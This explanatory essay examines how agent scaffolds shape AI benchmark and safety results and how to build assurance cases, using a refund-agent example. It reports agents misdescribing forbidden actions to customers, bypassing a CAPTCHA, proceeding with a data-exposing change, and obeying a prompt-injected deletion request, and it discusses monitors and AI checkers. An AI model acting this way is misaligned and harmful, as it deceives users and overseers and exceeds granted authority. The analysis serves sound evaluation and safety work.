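Every score comes from a model running in a scaffold, even if it is only a short prompt and a program that reads off the answer. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write a score as B(M, H), the result of model M in scaffold H. They point out that people read the same score as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress in the field, or as a fact about the particular agent tested. Only the last reading is safe without more evidence, because people who publish scores usually name the model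 but leave out most of the scaffold.

### Designs that separate the two

The simplest comparison keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model, as leaderboards do when they run every model in one standard scaffold. The resulting rankings are valid for that scaffold, but they may favour models that suit it. A team can also keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. This shows how much the scaffold matters for that model, but the result may not apply to other models.

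A full crossing tests every model in every scaffold. This illustrative table shows two models handling the shop's refunds in two versions of its scaffold.

| Correct refunds (illustrative) | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Model B | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Average | 92% | 94% | |

On average the models are equally good, and scaffold 2 is slightly better. Neither average would help the shop much, because model B is four points better than model A in scaffold 1 and four points worse in scaffold 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one thing depends on the other. Moving to scaffold 2 adds six points for model A and takes away two for model B, so the interaction is eight points. A shop that compared the models only in scaffold 1 would buy model B, and would then have the worse model after upgrading to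 scaffold 2.

Ablation means removing one part of a scaffold at a time and recording how far the score falls. It shows what a part contributes while all the others are in place, which can mislead when two parts do the same job. The refund agent's amount check blocks a $110 refund on $80 headphones, and a second program that calculated the refund from the order record would also prevent it. If the shop had both, the overpayment would still be blocked after removing either one, and somebody might conclude that the shop needs neither.

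### How much the scaffold changes capability

Some of the reported gaps are very large. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold specialised for repairing software, and 34% in a general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. These gaps therefore show how much worse a model can perform when a general tool is used for a specialised job, and are less informative about the choice between two good specialised tools.

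The choice of scaffold can also matter. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, six leading models finished within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. Adding parts to a scaffold does not always help. The software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

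Different teams built these systems with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The middle one retried failed tool calls and kept only relevant material in the prompt. The full one added self-checks, output validation and a way to return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised scores by between 8.5 and 13 points, depending on the model. Changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did.

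That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were in the grid. The three models had nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which kept the variation between them small. The minimal scaffold lacked almost everything useful, which increased the variation between scaffolds, and without it the same data give a ratio of about 3.3. Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the ranking reversed in six of the nine comparisons. But two of those reversals would disappear if GPT-5.4 had solved one more problem in each of its runs with the middle scaffold. The researchers don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability. Within those limits, I think they are right that the scaffold can matter more than the model.

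In banking work, by contrast, the choice of scaffold had little effect on scores. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A separate agent graded the resulting files against an average of 150 criteria per task. With Claude Opus 4.6, three open-source scaffolds all scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100. With GPT-5.2, they scored between 54.5 and 56.7, but repeated runs of the same model and scaffold had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points, so even that difference may be partly chance. The scaffold had a larger effect on speed. GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes per task in one scaffold and 16 in another.

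All three scaffolds were general-purpose, and the models had the same banking tools and task instructions in each. Swapping one scaffold for another changed scores little, but scores rose clearly when Lau and colleagues added banking conventions and formatting guidance to the prompt. Because the prompt is part of the scaffold, these results do not show that scaffolds hardly matter in banking.

BankerToolBench also shows how far an average score can be from reliability. GPT-5.4, the best model in the study, met just over half of the criteria by weight. Only 2% of its deliverables met every critical criterion, and bankers rated none of them ready to send to a client. The study compared scaffolds only on average score and running time, so it does not show whether one of them would produce usable work more often.

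### When changing the scaffold changes the ranking

A much larger study, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), tested combinations of five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It added two scaffolds that vendors had built for their own models, Claude Code for Claude and OpenAI's Codex for GPT. The table gives the results for two of the models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

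| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| The vendor's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which could easily be chance. But the gap between the two models changed by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, which is about three times the standard error if we treat each task as an independent trial. The interaction between model and scaffold is therefore probably real.

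Models did not always score highest in their own vendor's scaffold. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex did not give GPT its highest score on any of them. Spending more did not mean better results either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored eight points lower.

The logs show how a small design choice can suit one model and hurt another. PI, a bare scaffold, sets no time limit on commands. This suits GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own limit on more than half of the commands it runs there. When Kimi K3 attempted one task in PI, it started an image editor that waited indefinitely for input. The model received nothing further, and the run ended at the deadline without a result. Kimi K3 made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that scaffold stops a command after 300 seconds, so the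 model received a timeout message, worked out the cause and finished the task.

OpenHands creates a different problem by ending a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 of Kimi's runs because Kimi kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. Kimi's low scores in PI and OpenHands are therefore weak evidence about its ability to recover from errors. In openJiuwen, which avoids both problems, Kimi got its best score on all three benchmarks.

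Sometimes a scaffold raises the score by encouraging behaviour that the owner might not want. During a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message to continue, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks.

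Other studies have found smaller effects. Li and colleagues cite one in which the scaffold barely changed the pass rate, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In another study they cite, scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. The largest gaps seem to come from particular mismatches, such as a scaffold without a time limit paired with a model that never sets one. A team can't predict these mismatches from average scores, but it can often find them by reading a few dozen failed runs.

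### Taking one product apart

Comparing whole scaffolds does not show which part produces the benefit. The most detailed attempt to find out is the study of Leni by Dastidar, the company's chief executive. On spreadsheets, the bare model scored 80.25% and the full system scored 91.25%. The verification loop accounted for only 1.5 of the 11 percentage points gained.

Adding parts in sequence has a weakness similar to ablation's, because the order affects how much credit each part gets. The loop was added last, so it could fix only the errors that remained. It fixed 15% of them, which added 1.5 points. If it fixed the same share of the bare model's errors, of which there were nearly twice as many, it would add about 3 points.

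The loop's 1.5-point contribution is firmer than its size suggests, because it can be traced to individual tasks in the logs. In six of the 400 tasks, the verifier flagged a real error and the agent then repaired it. Comparing runs would be less reliable. Two runs of the full system, one of them disrupted by a server failure, disagreed on 11 tasks, and Dastidar treats differences below about 3 points as unresolved. The catch rate of 0.20 is less certain than the 1.5 points because it is based on only 40 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.10 to 0.35.

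The company can use even a rough catch rate to decide where to invest. Catching and repairing the 32 errors that the verifier missed would add at most 8 points, while repairing every error it already catches would add only half a point.

Dastidar's team also tried replacing the small, specially trained verifier with the large model that had produced the spreadsheet. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, because the large model tended to justify the cells it had just written. On a benchmark of questions with false premises, a similar swap reduced the share of questions the system correctly rejected by 4 to 5 percentage points.

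This fits the general finding that models are poor judges of their own work, but each swap was run only once. The small verifier also had the advantages of not having written the spreadsheet and of being trained for the job. Separating the effects of these advantages would require a third verifier, such as a large model from another company with no special training. Dastidar acknowledges that this test is missing.

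The company also corrected its score on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 77.6% to 75.2%. The original score counted the best of three runs on the easiest tasks. No customer could get that result, because choosing the best run requires knowing the right answer. The corrected score counts one attempt per task. The score would have been 83.0% if the company had counted the best of every stored run. Dastidar published the run records, including the unfavourable ones, which makes the study more credible than most vendors' claims. Nobody outside the company had replicated the study when the paper appeared.

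### Safety scores move too

Most safety benchmarks put questions to a bare model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether the results carry over to agents. It tested six models from February 2026, directly and in three scaffolds, and analysed about 60,000 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it.

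Two of the scaffolds barely changed the pooled safety score. One let the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise each answer. Each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance to mean "practically the same". The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

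On the sycophancy questions alone, map-reduce had an average effect of only 0.4 points. But the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Gringras also found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure reflects each scaffold's average effect, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so it doesn't show that safety tests can ignore the scaffold.

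Part of the map-reduce effect comes from how the benchmarks measure safety. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but map-reduce almost never included the options in the calls that answered the separate parts. In a follow-up experiment on matched questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time when given options and 53.3% when answering in their own words, although the two formats were also scored differently. A lower score under map-reduce may therefore mean that the scaffold changed the question, and that the model would still answer the original one as safely as before. A product that split up customers' requests could also lose important context, but these scores would not predict how much.

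Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, to build most of the test software. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

### Testing what an agent does

The refund agent's hazards are payments, so tests that score its actions are more relevant than tests that score its answers. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models of moderate size in a simulated bank, each with five scaffolds on 156 cases. The bank's rules included limits on fee refunds much like the shop's. Code scored each of the 3,120 conversations from the log of executed actions. It counted forbidden actions and wrongful refusals separately, so a scaffold could not score well just by blocking everything.

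Averaged over the four models, the scaffolds handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly. The score for qwen3.8-flash-next rose from 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy to 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, which moved it from last to first among the four models. The score for deepseek-v4.1-flash varied by less than two points across the scaffolds.

The direct test of whether scaffolds affect these models differently was inconclusive (p = 0.07). If the scaffolds had the same effect on every model, chance would still produce differences at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Seeing a clear effect in one model and none in another doesn't show that the effects differ, because noise may be hiding a similar effect in the second. Huyut calls the evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

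The evidence is stronger for the bank's reviewer, which cut the share of cases with a forbidden action from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals. In Leni's case, a model checking its own spreadsheets missed most of what a separate verifier had caught. The bank's reviewer may have done better because comparing a proposed action with a written rule is a narrower task than finding a mistake in a spreadsheet.

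The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit on cancelling a loan. Agents handled 67% of those cases correctly with or without the reviewer, presumably because both copies of the model miscounted the days. An early pilot with simpler rules gave the number of days in each case, and every scaffold scored at least 97%. The shop has a 30-day limit for returning faulty goods, so its workflow code should count the days and put the number in the prompt.

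In 26% of the cases with a forbidden action, the agent's message to the customer denied what the agent had just done. Typically it processed a late cancellation and then told the customer it was too late to cancel. Anyone who checked only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The rate was highest, at 41% of violations, in the scaffold where the model wrote its actions and its message to the customer in a single reply. The rate may be lower in practice, because the test used a scripted second message that assumed the agent had refused. The shop should still compare its agent's messages with the payment log.

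### Equal competence, unequal safety

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. If it fails to install a malicious program, it may be cautious, or it may be unable to install anything. To separate the two, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that required much the same work. A risky task counted only if the agent had completed its twin in all four attempts. An attack on that task succeeded if the agent caused harm in any of four attempts.

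In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless twins, but attacks succeeded on 24.3% of the eligible tasks for Qwen and 63.6% for GPT. A test of competence would not have revealed this difference, even in the right scaffold.

The scaffold can make just as large a difference. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the twins in both Codex and Mini-SWE-agent, a very small scaffold, but attacks succeeded on 77.0% of tasks in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. This may be partly because Codex's instructions urge the model to keep going until it has completely solved the problem. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but went ahead because the instructions seemed to rule out asking for confirmation. In another run, it read the same instructions differently and stopped. The instructions cannot be the whole explanation,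 since Qwen3.8-Max was safer in Codex than in Claude Code.

These figures are not failure rates for the commercial products. Feng and colleagues ran Codex without its approval requests or built-in sandbox, and Claude Code without its permission checks. They also counted a task if even one of four attempts went wrong, so the rate per attempt could be as low as a quarter of the reported figure.

When crossing models with scaffolds, Feng and colleagues left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex, because each scaffold discards the other company's hidden reasoning between steps. A low score for either pairing would have reflected the lost reasoning.

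### What a report should disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card". It would describe where the agent runs and for how long, its tools, what goes into its context, its rules for retrying and stopping, its logs, its checks and its permissions. They also suggest a minimum experiment of two models in two scaffolds, with the same tasks, test environment and stopping rules.

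A card for the refund agent would include the limit of two retries, the $200 ceiling, both prompts, the policy text and the name of the judging model. It should also record what happens when a check crashes, because that setting can undo the benefit of the others. Customers could then see which scaffold a company had picked, though disclosure would not stop the company from picking the one that makes its model look best, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

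Banking rules do not yet require much of this. According to Huyut, American regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. The British equivalent covers AI only as part of banks' general use of models. Huyut argues that banks should validate each model together with its scaffold, because customers deal with the two together.

### What each kind of evidence can support

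A test of a bare model can show that the model is able to do something. For the shop, it could show that a model understands refund policies well enough to be worth trying. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a product built on the model cannot do something, because a scaffold may supply the missing tool or instruction. Testing the bare model also cannot establish how often a product will cause harm. Even the rate at which the model proposes payments above $200 depends on the prompt, so the shop has to measure that rate with its own prompt and the kinds of requests it receives.

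A system test can support a claim about one model in one scaffold, on requests similar to those in the test. The shop needs this kind of evidence for its claim of fewer than one overpayment per thousand demands. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 test requests without a wrong payment. The model may have made no wrong proposals, or it may have made 200 and the checks may have stopped them all. Both systems get the same score, but the second could make many wrong payments if a check stopped running. The shop can tell them apart only if it records every proposal and rejection as well as the final payments.

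System tests also cover only the situations their designers thought of. If the simulated shop has no returns desk, testers cannot find out whether the agent would give a second refund to a customer who had already collected one at the desk.

Field data, meaning records of the system in real use, can reveal such cases. The double payments should show up when the shop reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. Field data also show how often customers make each kind of request, which test designers have to guess. If the shop sends a random half of its requests to each of two scaffolds, it can compare them on real work without worrying that one got the easier customers.

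But field data include only the errors that somebody notices. Customers may complain about receiving too little but probably won't report receiving too much. Those whom the agent refused because somebody had typed 14 days instead of 30 may have believed the agent. Complaints are also hard to trace to a cause when several parts change at once, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. A rare failure may not appear until the agent has made many thousands of payments. The shop would find more of these errors by randomly checking payments and refusals, which it already needs to do for its judging model.

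## Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

A test score applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and safety engineers have long held a similar view of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts from a definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". By that standard, nobody can say whether a model is safe before they know what people will use it for. But AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before anyone has built a product on them, and treat the results as evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues object that such evidence mostly shows that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not just because test flights end without a crash.

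Some of this disagreement is about what "safety" means. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, and milder harms, in discussions of AI than it does in safety engineering. The rest of the disagreement is practical, because it affects what people test and where they put safeguards.

### The argument for assuring systems

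The case for assuring systems instead of models has four steps:

1. Whether an output or an action does harm depends on how people use it.
2. A model usually lacks information about that use.
3. Nobody can show from the inside that an opaque model will behave well.
4. People should therefore assure the deployed system.

The first two steps come from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). One of its examples is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email never receives it. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research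 in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly, but they don't work out that case in detail. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Li and Zhao (2026) extend the argument to agents in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. An agent's action stays within bounds only if it uses no authority beyond what the user granted. A command to delete an account may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user authorized, and the text the model receives usually doesn't include that information. They conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, and that a mechanical check outside the model has to compare each action with the authority granted.

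They support this with an attack in which a document asks an agent to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing". A model trained to resist hidden instructions carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks of this kind, because the request contained none of the suspicious wording it had learned to reject. In another study they cite, models without this training often chose more powerful tools than a task needed. A broad tool may work without details that a narrow one requires, such as the name of a particular folder.

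The second step is usually true, but Li and Zhao draw too strong a conclusion from it. In their example, the model without the special training refused to delete the account, although it had no more information about the user's authority. Its training had evidently given it some useful caution. A scaffold can also supply missing information. In replays of Anthropic's cybersecurity incident, a firm note did this and stopped Claude Opus 4.7, although such notes can lose their effect within a few turns. Neither training nor prompts can supply some facts, such as a returns-desk refund that is not yet in the order record.

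The third step comes from *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). Rushby also worked on the argument about possibly perfect channels. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers do not know this about a neural network, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. Testing alone is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system fails and why it has the properties they rely on.

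The third step is independent of the first two. A network that recognises pedestrians may have only one use and all the information it needs, and still be opaque. Better methods for inspecting networks would weaken that step, but a model still could not tell a phishing email from an honest one.

### From perception to everything

Bloomfield and Rushby place AI systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Self-driving cars are near the first end and contain a lot of conventional engineering that can check or limit the AI parts. Systems built for a specific purpose, such as logistics, come next, and engineers can use that purpose to work out which hazards to look for and how dependable the system must be. Further along the scale, a general-purpose language model performs most of a product's functions inside a thin wrapper. The most extreme present-day systems are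 general agents that can do almost anything a person does at a computer, and it is hard even to specify what a correct result would be for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that as AI takes over more of a system, people should move from asking for "safe AI" to asking for "safe use of AI", although people tend to do the reverse. The distinction comes from *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which argues that a system with serious risks can be safe even if nobody has shown that the AI inside it is. Insisting on safe AI can be counterproductive, because engineers struggle to demonstrate that the AI is safe and may then leave it out of systems it would have made safer.

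The refund agent is a fairly narrow system, because workflow code decides when to call the model and what can happen to its proposals. If the shop gave the same model a browser, a mailbox and a company credit card, the product would move to the broad end of the scale. The model would be unchanged, but the shop would have many more hazards to consider and far fewer rules that code could enforce.

### What still has to happen in the model

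*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. This claim about where to intervene can be true even if harm always depends on use, because changing the model may still be the easiest or most effective way to prevent a harm.

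A crude rule inside the model can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the information to apply a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to its argument. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, which makes it another case of missing context. They still thought it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nude images. Users lose much less from that than they would if models refused every email.

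A system argument may also require something specific of the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is that the services miss a fire, so engineers set requirements for the alert system, such as identifying 95% of the active fires that its instrument records and locating each to within 200 metres. These requirements apply to the whole service, but the service cannot meet them unless the satellite's neural network is good at recognising fires. In other systems, checks outside the model can reduce what is required of it. For example, if a drone has a monitor that blocks sudden changes of direction, the network that steers it may need less assurance.

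### Hazards that travel with the model

Some hazards come from what a model can do, and remain when it is used in many products. Habli and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own, since making a biological weapon, for example, also requires intent and resources. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it, and that the basic information is already on the internet.

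This is true but does not settle much, because a hazard is something that *can* lead to harm, usually in combination with other conditions. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal, describes a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models to help prepare terrorist activity. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help despite the models' guardrails. The article distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much it does give.

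That limit can rise when someone builds a better scaffold, so testers should look for it with the best scaffolds they can make. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think attempts to attack a model should serve as early warning of what criminals may soon be able to do. They think outside groups should lead this work because a developer has little reason to build the most effective attack on its own product.

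Bloomfield and Rushby also recognise that harm may come from a system's capabilities instead of its failures. But in October 2025 they dismissed the most extreme dangers as remote, partly because they thought AI was a long way from real intelligence. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so that part of their argument now looks weak.

### When users bring their own scaffold

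The fourth step assumes there is a deployed system to assure. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can run the model in their own scaffold. The refund agent's $200 limit protects the shop because the shop wants it there, but someone who wants to do harm will leave such checks out.

Safeguards inside the model may not last either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, warns that users can get around them by training the model further, and that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. The measures most likely to survive are therefore those that stop the model from learning the dangerous ability.

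*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes capability controls applied to the training data, the weights and the surrounding system. It recommends combining all three because each fails in a different way. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data often removes knowledge that also has good uses. It may also fail to prevent a dangerous ability completely if a model can piece that ability together from harmless things it has learned.

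Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence at the places where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner, for example, works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message, and whichever scaffold the model ran in. They also argue for judging a release by the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. Their argument is convincing for phishing, where some failures are tolerable and defenders can improve their filters, but less so for an attack in which a single success could kill many people.

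### When only another AI can check

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that external checks often need AI too. A conventional program can check some of a model's outputs, but if a task requires AI because nobody can write down rules for it, a checker will probably require AI for the same reason. Assurance meant to come from outside the opaque model then depends on a second opaque model.

They ask for AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are shown to be more reliable. Earlier studies suggest that this is hard to achieve, since nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. A checker can still help if its job is narrower than the job it checks, as with the simulated bank's reviewer, which compared each action with a written rule. The shop can also measure how often its judge accepts wrong proposals, even if nobody understands how the judge works.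 All of these arguments assume that errors are accidental, which would not hold for a model that acted against its checks.

### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) try to join the two approaches. Downstream safety concerns a product in its context. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit the force it uses on frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mostly need an off switch that maintenance staff can use before they come close. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, including whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

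Car makers can already analyse a part without knowing its final use, by treating it as a "safety element out of context". One of the paper's authors advised on such an analysis of a motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering all these possibilities was more complicated than analysing a single real design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

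McDermid and colleagues therefore want upstream work to identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and do not expect it to certify the model for every use. Downstream engineers can then translate those failures into hazards of their own product. For example, many models get worse when conditions differ from their training data, so engineers working on a self-driving car trained in France would ask whether German road signs could cause it to steer dangerously. The refund shop might learn that a model often miscounts days, as the models in the simulated bank apparently did, and would then look for refunds that the agent wrongly refuses or allows near the 30-day limit. McDermid and colleagues say this translation still needs research, and will need automated tools because products and models change so quickly.

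Other upstream concerns extend beyond any one product. McDermid and colleagues compare them to what aerospace engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines all at once. They give the example of booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time. Suppose 5,000 shops build refund agents on the same model, and someone finds a sentence that gets false claims past all of them. With 100 payments of $200 from each shop, the thief would collect $100 million. Each shop would lose $20,000, and its payment limit would have worked as intended. No single shop's assurance case would have shown the size of this risk, which is one reason McDermid and colleagues want national AI regulators to work alongside those for particular industries.

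They also sketch a combined safety case, which Habli and colleagues develop further. Claims about the model support an argument about the system, which supports an argument about whether its use is ethically acceptable. This works well for the refund agent or the wildfire satellite, but less well for a model that anyone can download, because there is no single system for the claims about the model to support. McDermid and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety that is also a river in its own right.

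### One model in two scaffolds

The model in the refund agent could also run in a fraudster's scaffold, where it would write complaints about headphones that were never faulty and send them to hundreds of shops. Each complaint would read just like an honest one. The shop worries that the model will propose wrong payments, but the fraudster's scaffold would be dangerous because the model writes complaints well.

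Most of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A model that refused to write complaints would let down honest customers, and the model cannot check whether the headphones work. The shops can defend themselves better, for example by asking for the headphones back. Studies of agents increasingly take the same view. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests the combination of model, scaffold and environment, and *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that safety rankings of models can change substantially between scaffolds.

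But the model is equally able to write convincing complaints in bulk in both scaffolds, and its provider may be better placed than any shop to notice the misuse. If the fraudster uses the model through the provider's service, the provider can see one account writing hundreds of complaints to different shops. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to spot across an account's history than by judging each request alone. This monitoring is outside both the model and the refund agent, so safeguards outside the model don't have to be left to the deployer. If the fraudster has downloaded the weights, the provider cannot do this monitoring.

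### One scaffold around two models

The rate of wrong payments depends on the model and the scaffold together, so two models that are each right on nine proposals in ten can produce different rates in the refund agent's scaffold. If the judge shares many of the first model's misunderstandings, the checks might accept 20% of that model's wrong proposals. If the second model makes different mistakes, the checks might accept only 2% of them. By the earlier calculation, about 2.3% of payments would be wrong with the first model and 0.23% with the second. Neither model is safer in general, since a different judge could reverse the order.

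The earlier bound of about one in a thousand for the hazard of a single payment above $200 allowed for a model that proposes such a payment every time. Replacing the model therefore does not affect the bound, provided the code that runs the check stays the same. Neither model would prevent the double payment after a visit to the returns desk.

The two experiments separate claims that people often combine when they call an AI product safe. The examples in the table are illustrative.

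| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write convincing false complaints | The model | Attempts with the best available scaffolds |
| No single payment exceeds $200 | The scaffold | Review and tests of the check and the code that runs it |
| Fewer than one overpayment per thousand demands | The model and scaffold, in this shop's use | Tests on typical requests and checked payment records |
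| No one trick works on thousands of shops at once | All the systems that share the model | Knowledge of who uses the model and which weaknesses they share |

One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but the claim that it cannot is much harder to support, because someone may later build a better scaffold. A provider that relies on such a claim has to keep testing the same model as other people's scaffolds improve. If the weights are public, the provider also has to test versions that users have trained further.

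## Building an assurance case around an unreliable model

The refund shop has to join claims about the model, the checks, its records and its staff into one argument that a sceptic can examine, and decide how much of that argument should depend on the model. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a scale of approaches. It runs from "trustworthiness", where engineers claim that the AI component itself behaves well, to "dependability", where they assume almost nothing about the component and rely on simpler guards around it. Most of the refund agent's case belongs near the dependability end, but it still needs a few claims about the model.

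### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the agent never pays the same refund twice". Evidence is something people have observed, such as a test result, a payment log or the findings of a code review. The argument connects the two in steps that each support one claim with narrower claims or with evidence, leading up to a single main claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby call their version of this method Assurance 2.0. They want each step to rest on an established theory and the whole argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. Favourable evidence alone cannot achieve this, so authors and reviewers look for defeaters, specific reasons why the argument might fail, and record them next to the claims they threaten. If the team cannot refute a defeater, it has to change the system, narrow the claim, or leave the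 defeater in the case as a doubt that somebody has knowingly accepted.

Suppose staff mark 3,000 old refunds as right or wrong to find out how often the agent overpays. One defeater is that the staff worked from the order record, so they couldn't tell when the returns desk had already paid a refund. The team can fix this by also giving them the desk's till receipts. Another is that the judging model might crash and let every payment through. The team can refute this by switching it off in a test and confirming that payments stop. A third is that customers may lie about faults. Nobody can refute this, so the shop narrows "overpays" to mean paying more than its policy grants if the customer's description is true, and keeps fraud in the case as an accepted doubt.

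Assurance 2.0 also separates what somebody measured from what they want to conclude. "The agent overpaid on none of 3,000 test requests" is a measurement. Concluding from it that the agent overpays on fewer than one real request in a thousand requires both a statistical theory and a reason to believe that the test requests resemble real ones.

### The top claim and its hazards

The earlier claim, fewer than one overpayment per thousand demands, left out customers who receive too little and requests that go to staff. A fuller version might read:

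*On written requests about orders from the shop's own website, the refund service, including its staff, overpays on fewer than one request in 1,000 and underpays on fewer than one in 200. The agent sends a single payment above $200 on fewer than one request in 10,000. Staff answer every request they receive within two working days.*

The case would also list the exact model version, prompts, policy text and code.

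The shop then divides the permitted failures among the hazards. All the figures in this section's tables are illustrative.

| Hazard | Main safeguard | Allowed per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a claim it should refuse, or pays too much for a valid one | Amount check and judge | 5 |
| The returns desk has already paid | Up-to-date refund record | 1 |
| The agent sends the same refund twice | A key built from the claim number | 1 |
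| The money goes to another customer | The account must match the order | 1 |
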